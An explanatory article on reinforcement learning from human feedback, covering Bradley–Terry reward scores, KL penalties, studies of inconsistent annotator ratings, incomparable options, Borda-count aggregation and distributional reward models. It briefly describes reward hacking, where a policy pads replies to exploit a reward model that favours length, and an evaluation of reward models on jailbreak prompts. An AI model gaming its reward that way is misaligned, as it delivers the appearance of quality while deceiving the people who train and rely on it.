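# Continual learning from human feedback when human preferences have no clear mathematical form

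## Preferences, reward scores and the feedback loop

Continual learning from human feedback means repeatedly updating an AI system based on people's reactions to its output. Most of these systems are language models, which write text in response to a prompt. Nobody has written down a rule for what makes an answer good, whereas an engineer tuning a motor can write down the goal, such as the least energy per trip, and search for settings that reach it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to the difficulty people often have in expressing what they want from a system.

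*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the much older ambition to treat wants as quantities from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham, who argued that everything in life could be weighed, to today's scoring models. All of this work assumes that all preferences and goals can be measured. According to the paper, the social sciences have rarely settled in theory whether they can, and different fields instead agreed on ways of measuring them.

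### From one reaction to the next version

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a letter to her landlord. It shows her two drafts, and she picks the shorter one. The company stores her request, both drafts and her choice, along with many thousands of such records from other people. Engineers use the records to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a score. They tune it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones, then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. When the next person asks the retrained chatbot for help with a similar letter, the two drafts on offer already reflect earlier users' choices.

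Feedback is anything a person says or does that a system uses as evidence of how well it did. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes side-by-side replies, thumbs up and down, and image generators that offer several pictures and record which one the user takes. Implicit feedback comes from behaviour instead of a rating. Lambert and colleagues give the examples of spending time on a page, closing a tab and asking the model the same question again, and they complain that developers adopt these proxies without considering how they will interact with later training. All this feedback is evidence of a preference, which is a person's ranking of one option over another. A click also reflects the particular screen and moment in which someone made it, and the screen's layout can affect the choice.

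The feedback loop can run at different speeds. In a single training run, a team collects human comparisons once, fits the reward model to them, freezes it, and trains the chatbot to score well on it. No one gives feedback on the chatbot's replies during this training, so by the end it may be writing replies unlike any that people compared.

Training in repeated rounds closes that gap at intervals. In each round, the team gathers new comparisons of the newest model's replies and trains on them. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as six weekly batches, with the hope that the model visibly improves by the fourth or fifth. Fresh replies matter because each model has its own habits of phrasing and error, which comparisons of another model's replies may miss. Reinforcement learning researchers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the same version of the model that is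 being trained. Practitioners use the term a little loosely, for data from the current family of models.

Updating during use is even faster, with the system changing within days or hours in response to live users' reactions. This leaves little time to inspect the data, and the users whose reactions train the model are also affected by the changes. Lambert and colleagues warned in 2023 that tuning popular models on user experience could produce complex dynamics, in which desired capabilities appear and disappear over repeated training.

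### When a ranking can become a number

At every speed, the loop depends on turning rankings into scores. A utility function does this by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard result that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the person's ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A ranking with both properties puts the options in a single order, so they can be numbered. For choices under risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C,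 some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. A person whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles by their average utility.

People do not obviously meet either of the basic conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Sometimes more thought or information would fill such a gap in her preferences in exactly one way. Sometimes several ways of filling it would be equally faithful to her, and sometimes nothing would fill it because the goods have no common measure. This last kind of gap differs from a tie, because a small improvement to one option should break a tie, but slightly better-preserved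 pyramids would not help her choose.

Economists who hold that a preference is simply a disposition to choose avoid the problem, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers reject that view and treat preference as a judgement that explains choices. A feedback screen with two replies and no button for "neither" builds the economists' view into the data, whatever its designers believe. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, as Lambert reports, but reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training, so the training data no longer showed whether a choice had been hard or easy.

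Transitivity can fail when different features stand out in different comparisons. Someone may compare one pair of cars on speed, a second on safety and a third on looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. A person with these preferences will pay a little for each swap to a preferred car, and after three swaps will have the original car and less money. This gives people a reason to get rid of circular preferences, but it does not show that they have done so before they rate replies.

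Preferences can also fail in a subtler way that matters for systems that change in small steps. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two adjacent cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, a user who could only compare each version of a chatbot with the previous one might be indifferent to every change, even if they would clearly prefer the first version to the latest.

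### The Bradley–Terry formula

Rankings alone would give a reward model an order and no distances. The usual way to get distances is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. A beats B 50% of the time when their scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, and 88% when it is 2 points higher. Each extra point multiplies the odds that A wins by about 2.7. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, so the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even before anyone has compared them.

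Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each recorded choice, the reward model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored that reply one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a reply is good, since it may be the better of two bad ones.

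*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single scale underlies them, probabilities depend only on the gap in score, and judgements don't depend on who is judging. It adds that practice often violates these assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about people that would justify the formula. Every response has one true, fixed value. Each annotator (a person who labels data) sees that value through a personal bias and always picks the response that then looks better. The differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, which has a bell-like curve. These assumptions treat disagreement as error around a right answer, so when two people want different things, the difference counts as bias.

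The prediction depends mostly on the assumption that gaps on a single scale add up, and less on the exact curve. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives the older model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the 73% and 73% in the example lead to 89% instead of 88%.

That assumption is also much harder to check for replies than for sports teams, which play many matches and which statisticians have long ranked with the same formula. Sun and colleagues contrast public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with reward modelling, where a given reply typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to estimate a new reply's score from its resemblance to others.

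As in the car example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces circular preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that no assignment of one score per option can represent circular preferences. A group's average preferences can be circular even when no member's are. The fitting procedure still returns scores when people's preferences do not fit the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's actual choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

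Because of this weighting, the scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, which hides the person's strong preferences. If A–B and B–C appear ten times as often as C–A, the best fit puts A above C and predicts that A wins about 81% of the time, although the person still picks C over A 73% of the time. In a feedback loop, the model's own replies determine which pairs people see, so the scores can change even when people's preferences don't.

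Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured how much someone prefers one thing to another by the gambles that person would accept. Even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits, the distances between its scores measure only how reliably people choose one thing over another. Almost everyone would take eleven pounds over ten, so the fitted distance would be enormous even though the difference is one pound. Sun and colleagues argue that distances hardly matter, because a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is true of a system that writes several replies and keeps the top-scoring one, but the standard training objective adds and averages scores, so the distances affect the result.

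### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a policy to score highly on a reward model or on another signal derived from people. The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The usual objective is to find the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

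In the formula, x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses, so the expected reward rises as the policy shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the objective, and the whole subtracted term is the KL penalty.

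Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model produces equally often, and A scores one point higher. The best policy then produces A 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. The scores are the same in both cases, so whether a mild preference stays mild depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

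When training is repeated, the team must also choose a reference model for each new round. Suppose it uses the latest policy each time, keeps β at 1, and the scores don't change. The odds on A then grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. Two rounds bring A to 88%, and ten rounds give the same result as a single run with β at 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If the team keeps the original model as the reference, A is still at 73% after ten rounds, but the penalty then also discourages responses that people have newly come to want if the original model seldom wrote them.

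Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio. This removes a stage of training but keeps the formula's assumptions about people.

Whatever the training method, the reward score stands in for human preferences, which the objective does not include directly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why training needs restraint. Overoptimisation means raising the score so far that the quality it was meant to measure falls. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing what was wanted, as when a reward model scores longer replies higher and the policy learns to pad its replies.

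The KL penalty also does less to preserve a model than its form suggests, because training computes it only on the prompts in the current mix. An update that teaches a warmer tone in casual conversation may damage the model's arithmetic, and if the mix contains no arithmetic, the objective won't measure the damage. This loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the old and new tasks use the same weights. Stability and adaptability are in tension because anything that holds the weights in place to protect what a system has learned also slows it in learning what people want now.

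Engineers took most of these methods from control problems, where the goal is fixed. Human preferences drift, as Lambert and colleagues note, and a system that talks to people every day may be one of the causes. Anyone who proposes to keep training a model on human reactions therefore has to answer two questions. The first is whether people hold some ranking steadily enough for a score to represent it. The second is whether repeated training stays close to that ranking when each version of the model helps produce the data for the next. These questions are separate because training can drift away from preferences that haven't changed, and it can also closely track preferences that it is changing.

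## Whether people's answers express a stable preference

Training a reward model assumes that each recorded choice is evidence of a preference the person already had and would still have tomorrow. Lambert and colleagues list the existence of human preferences first among the assumptions behind RLHF. The most direct test of this assumption is to ask the same person the same question twice, but feedback datasets seldom allow this because annotators rarely see the same reply again.

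Two datasets allow a partial check of whether people's answers express a stable preference. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harm. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses both to argue that many annotations record either no preference or one that the question itself produced.

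### The same reply, scored twice

The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. They measured similarity with a small language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

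Both percentages count some reasonable differences as inconsistencies. The PRISM search matched prompts, and 70 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts had different replies, so the annotator may have thought one reply was better. In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the annotator also judged that prompt much more harmful. The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs are counted. A wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, with the same similarity threshold, gives 55%.

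A stricter test in PRISM kept only cases in which one annotator had scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 such cases the scores were at least 15 points apart, and the average gap was 35 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache got 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers started from pairs they already knew to be inconsistent, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often such large swings happen.

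### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response by what produced them, and they propose a different test and treatment for each.

| Type of response | What produces it | How it shows in the data | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task demands an answer | Very different scores for the same item at different times, when the item offers little to have a view about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
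| Constructed preference | The person puts a judgement together on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores that change with the wording when the meaning stays the same | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention, or confusion about the task or the scale | High scores for obvious failures, or choices that change with the order of presentation | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
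| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may be only half formed | Answers that hold across time, wording and related items | Train on it |

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or as evasive. Four cases were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The researchers saw a genuine but unsettled preference in the remaining case, where a chatbot agreed with a political statement and got scores of 63 and 85.

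These labels rest on the researchers' reading of each exchange. They considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so their finding that all 18 cases of small talk were non-attitudes partly follows from the method. PRISM's scores also apply to turns within longer conversations, where the same words may be apt at one point and useless at another. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no view can produce the same scores as someone with a very unstable view.

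Two annotators may understand "helpful" differently, with one always rewarding information and the other always rewarding emotional support. Repeated questions also cannot reveal this difference, because each annotator would pass every consistency test. Disagreement between annotators is therefore a separate problem from inconsistency in one annotator's answers.

### Earlier evidence from surveys and gambles

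The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied how well Americans' political opinions fitted together and whether they lasted. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, people's answers on some issues were so inconsistent over two and four years that they seemed almost random. Converse called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay. Ghafouri and colleagues review later survey research, which found that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

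The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from bets. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates were given pairs of bets. In each pair, the safer bet had a higher chance of winning and the riskier one had a larger prize. For example, the safer bet might offer a 90% chance of £4 and the riskier one a 30% chance of £12, both worth £3.60 on average. The students first chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later priced each bet on its own. The researchers varied whether students priced the bets as sellers or as buyers, and whether they played for real or earned an hourly wage. Students who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

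Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at £3 and the riskier bet at £4. No utility function can produce both her choice and her prices. If the safer bet is as good to her as £3 and the riskier bet is as good as £4, she should choose the riskier bet, because £4 is better than £3.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to how people think through each task. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing, usually not far enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. The researchers saw no need to call this irrational, but they doubted that expected utility describes how people decide. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports their repeat of the study in a Las Vegas casino, where patrons showed the same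 reversals. A company that collects both side-by-side choices and scores out of 100 could likewise find that the two rank replies in opposite orders, even though the same people gave both.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which some individuals' choices formed a circle. He used five gambles, ordered so that the chance of winning rose slightly at each step, from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the larger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the first gamble and the last, and many people chose the last because it was likelier to win. They therefore preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on to the fifth, but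 preferred the fifth to the first. Tversky repeated each choice many times and found this pattern in some people's most frequent choices. He had picked participants who showed signs of it in an earlier session, so his results don't establish how common it is.

Paul Slovic drew on this line of research in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). As Ghafouri and colleagues report, he argued that people build a preference when asked for one, from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Their answers still give information about what matters to them, but may change when other considerations come to mind.

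### How wording changes harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven PluriHarms pairs were the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

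A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair may not be. One version asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could interpret the first as sabotage and the second as reckless management.

This instability matters for a reward model when it shifts the average answer. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave answers that differed by more than 30 points between the two versions, but the versions averaged 48 and 49 because the differences cancelled out. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. Adding more annotators would smooth out the variation in the app pair, but the 15-point gap between the reactor requests would remain.

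Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent annotators differ from consistent ones in the harm they see. For each annotator, they measured the variance in scores for different prompts on the same harm theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio below 1 means that a person's scores are more alike within a theme than across random prompts. The average ratio was clearly below 1.

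The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. The second effect looks smaller in the detailed results, because the 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of annotators. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. For the labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

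Less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between the inconsistency ratio and the average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels towards leniency. But their ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it does not test whether someone would score the same prompt the same way twice. An annotator who gives every prompt on a theme 95 counts as more consistent than one who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could explain some of the link between consistency and higher scores. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators by this ratio would produce a better reward model.

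### When neither option is better

More careful measurement would help with inattention and wording, but on some questions people may have no preference to measure. Suppose a woman is choosing between law and teaching. She knows both jobs well and prefers neither. Someone then offers her a slightly better-paid version of the law job. She prefers it to the original law job but still does not prefer it to teaching.

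As with the pyramids and the panda, she has no ranking between law and teaching, rather than ranking them equally. If both jobs had the same number, the better-paid law job would have a higher one, and she would have to prefer it to teaching, which she does not. No assignment of one number to each option therefore fits all three of her judgements.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, which no common measure can rank. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they can still be comparable, and calls such options "on a par". On either view, giving each option a single score misrepresents the choice.

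A defender of utility functions can reply that the woman has a preference but has not thought enough to know it. Chang answers that the same pattern appears even when the chooser is the authority, such as on whether coffee tastes better to her than tea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also cites experiments in which people's preferences turned out to be incomplete.

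Another reply extends the money pump argument from circular preferences to gaps, where a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't consider them equal. Someone with such a gap between law and teaching might swap a law job for a teaching job, then swap that for a lower-paid version of the law job, because she has no preference against either swap. She would end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's argument that she can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She can follow that rule without ranking law against teaching.

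The Bradley–Terry formula has the same problem with choice frequencies. If she picks law over teaching half the time, the formula gives the two equal scores. If she picks the better-paid law job over the original 99% of the time, the better-paid job scores 4.6 points higher. The formula then predicts that she will also pick it over teaching 99% of the time, even though the small pay rise barely changes that choice.

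### An assistant's role as the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to align an AI system with, except in narrow tasks. In their account, people judge the options by separate values, such as honesty and kindness, weigh those values against each other if they can, and then choose. A recorded choice shows only the result, so a reward model has little information to use when a new situation calls for a different weighing.

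Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet standards that suit their role. For a narrow tool, these are the standards of its task. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It would not claim to be certain of what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would respect the values behind a request and leave room for them to change, and it might refuse to help harm others. It would still have to learn what each user prefers, but they treat that as separate from learning how to help.

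In their view, RLHF often works this way already. Developers usually ask annotators how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful, and annotators can answer these questions without consulting their own tastes. A person who dislikes poetry can still tell whether a poem has the fourteen lines the user asked for.

The proposal works well for the choice between two careers. An annotator only has to judge whether the reply described both jobs accurately and left the decision to the woman, not whether law is better than teaching. But someone still has to judge whether a reply meets the standard, and the PluriHarms scores, which are judgements of this kind, changed with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues expect similar trouble with written principles, because people may give different levels of support to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Role-specific standards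 therefore guide a system when a preference is missing, but they do not make human ratings more stable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards, so disagreement between people remains a problem.

### What varying answers can reveal

The main reply to doubts about stability is that a person's inconsistent answers can still be useful. Random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, assume that an option's value to someone varies around an average, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations shows a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it.

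Choices made by people with no view do limited damage if they are random. Suppose people with a view pick a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, and 40% of all choices are coin flips. People still choose the correct answer 74% of the time overall. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores falls from 2.2 points to about 1, but their order stays the same.

Variation can explain some circular choices. Someone might rank three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, yet this person picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Tversky looked for cycles in which people made each choice more than half the time, and a mixture like this one can produce them. His results therefore do not rule out that people's rankings were transitive on each occasion but changed between occasions.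 More flexible random-utility models can also fit the woman's career choices. They let the values of the two law jobs rise and fall together, so she nearly always chooses the better-paid one over the original but chooses it over teaching only about half the time.

In many comparisons, people's preferences are also stable to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have steady preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, such as when one is right and the other wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add everyday tasks such as grocery shopping and travel planning, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Strong political and moral opinions can also last. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Even in the reactor pair, 58% of annotators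 gave scores within 15 points of each other.

The defenders of scores are right about these comparisons, and about random variation around a real preference when there are enough answers to average. The critics are right about three other kinds of judgement. In small talk, annotators have little reason to prefer one reply to another, so a fine-grained scale mostly adds noise. On contested questions of harm or tone, answers can vary with the wording or layout, and a reward model may then learn to reward phrasing. In choices between incomparable options, a random-utility model can reproduce how often someone picks each one, but training can still turn a slight imbalance into firm advice. If the woman picks law in 55% of her answers, the fitted scores for the two careers differ by only 0.2 points. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially recommended each career equally often would end up recommending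 law 88% of the time.

Developers could find out which kind of judgement they are collecting by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and also recommend an "unsure" button. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

Repeating questions matters more when a system keeps learning. If a user rates a reply highly in March and poorly in April, their preferences may have changed, perhaps because of the system itself, or they may never have had a steady view. Asking again after a day and after a month would help distinguish these cases. If preferences are drifting, answers should agree closely after a day and less closely after a month, whereas if the user has no steady view, answers will already differ the next day. Without that comparison, a system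 that favours recent feedback will treat random changes in people's answers as new preferences.

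## Fitting one score to people who disagree

Even if everyone has steady, transitive preferences and reports them accurately, a reward model gives each reply a single score, so it has to combine the choices of people who want different things. Engineers seldom pick a rule for this, but the training loss implies one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule and shows where it goes wrong.

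They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. The day of the week and the instructions a rater followed can also be hidden context. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college, and asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves its answers for the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

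### How strength of preference gets lost

Suppose reply A would benefit 60% of raters by 1 point more than reply B, and B would benefit the other 40% by 5 points more than A. If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. But B's average benefit is 1.4 points higher than A's, because 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

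Collecting more comparisons would not fix this. If B's supporters gained only 1 point from B, they would make the same choices, yet the average benefit would favour A by 0.2 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training gets the order right when people's benefits are scattered around the average in the same way for every reply. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to some users and hardly at all to others.

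How consistently raters choose can reveal some of the missing information. Suppose raters choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own benefits as scores. A's supporters then pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters pick B more than 99% of the time. B wins 56% of all comparisons, so the fitted score favours B. If every benefit were ten times larger, nearly all raters would pick the option they prefer, and A would win 60% again.

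Maximising average benefit has its own problems. It requires comparing one person's 5 points with another's 1 point. It can also cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

With more than two replies, standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

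1. At the best fit, a small change to one reply's score cannot reduce the loss. This is true only when the reply's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count.
2. The formula predicts that a reply with a higher score wins more often against any given opponent, so its average predicted win rate is also higher.
3. A reply therefore has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

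The proof assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models must score all replies with the same weights, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model scores one reply below another even though every rater prefers the first.

Suppose three of five raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority prefers A to each of the other replies, so A's average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 70%. If all pairs appear equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.3 points higher than A's. This gives B a predicted 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

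Ranking B first may be reasonable, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. The developer can also change the outcome unintentionally. Some teams reduce each pair to its majority choice before training, which makes the model rank replies by how many majority contests they win and puts A first.

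The result also depends on which other replies are in the data. Without C, A beats B. If the data contain four paraphrases of A instead of one, A also wins, averaging 54% against 52% for B. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so how they tend to phrase replies can affect which answer wins. One proposed correction gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

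Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If two of A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 50% and A would win. Users who understood how a chatbot learned from their choices could do the same.

### Learning a spread of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a distribution of possible scores. One version learns an average and a standard deviation for each reply. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. If A's average is 1 point higher, that chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A second, categorical version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

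They first tested the idea on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value therefore rose steadily from 0 to 1, but the options above 0.8 lost to all those below it whenever the coin flip made them worth nothing. An option just below 0.8 won about 90% of its comparisons, and one just above won about 45%. The ordinary model's scores followed the Borda count, while the distributional models gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

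Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged half of its comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Combining the halves hides which standard a rater used. The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They had one safe and one harmful reply to each jailbreak, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher.

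| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

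The cautious versions judge each reply by the score at the lowest 1% of its range. This penalises replies that are excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. Without this rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did, so learning a range did not help by itself. The experiment tested only reward models, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

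The distributional models detected the mixture. The reply itself explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions differ so much on the same data, the measure is better for comparing datasets than for judging one alone. A developer can take a wide spread as a sign that people disagree about a reply, but still cannot learn from comparisons how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it.

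### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes a group has no consistent ranking to learn, even though each member has one. Suppose three equal groups rank three versions of a chatbot in these orders:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Suppose a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, as one person's choices would be if they switched between these rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, as *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) recounts. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split in every comparison.

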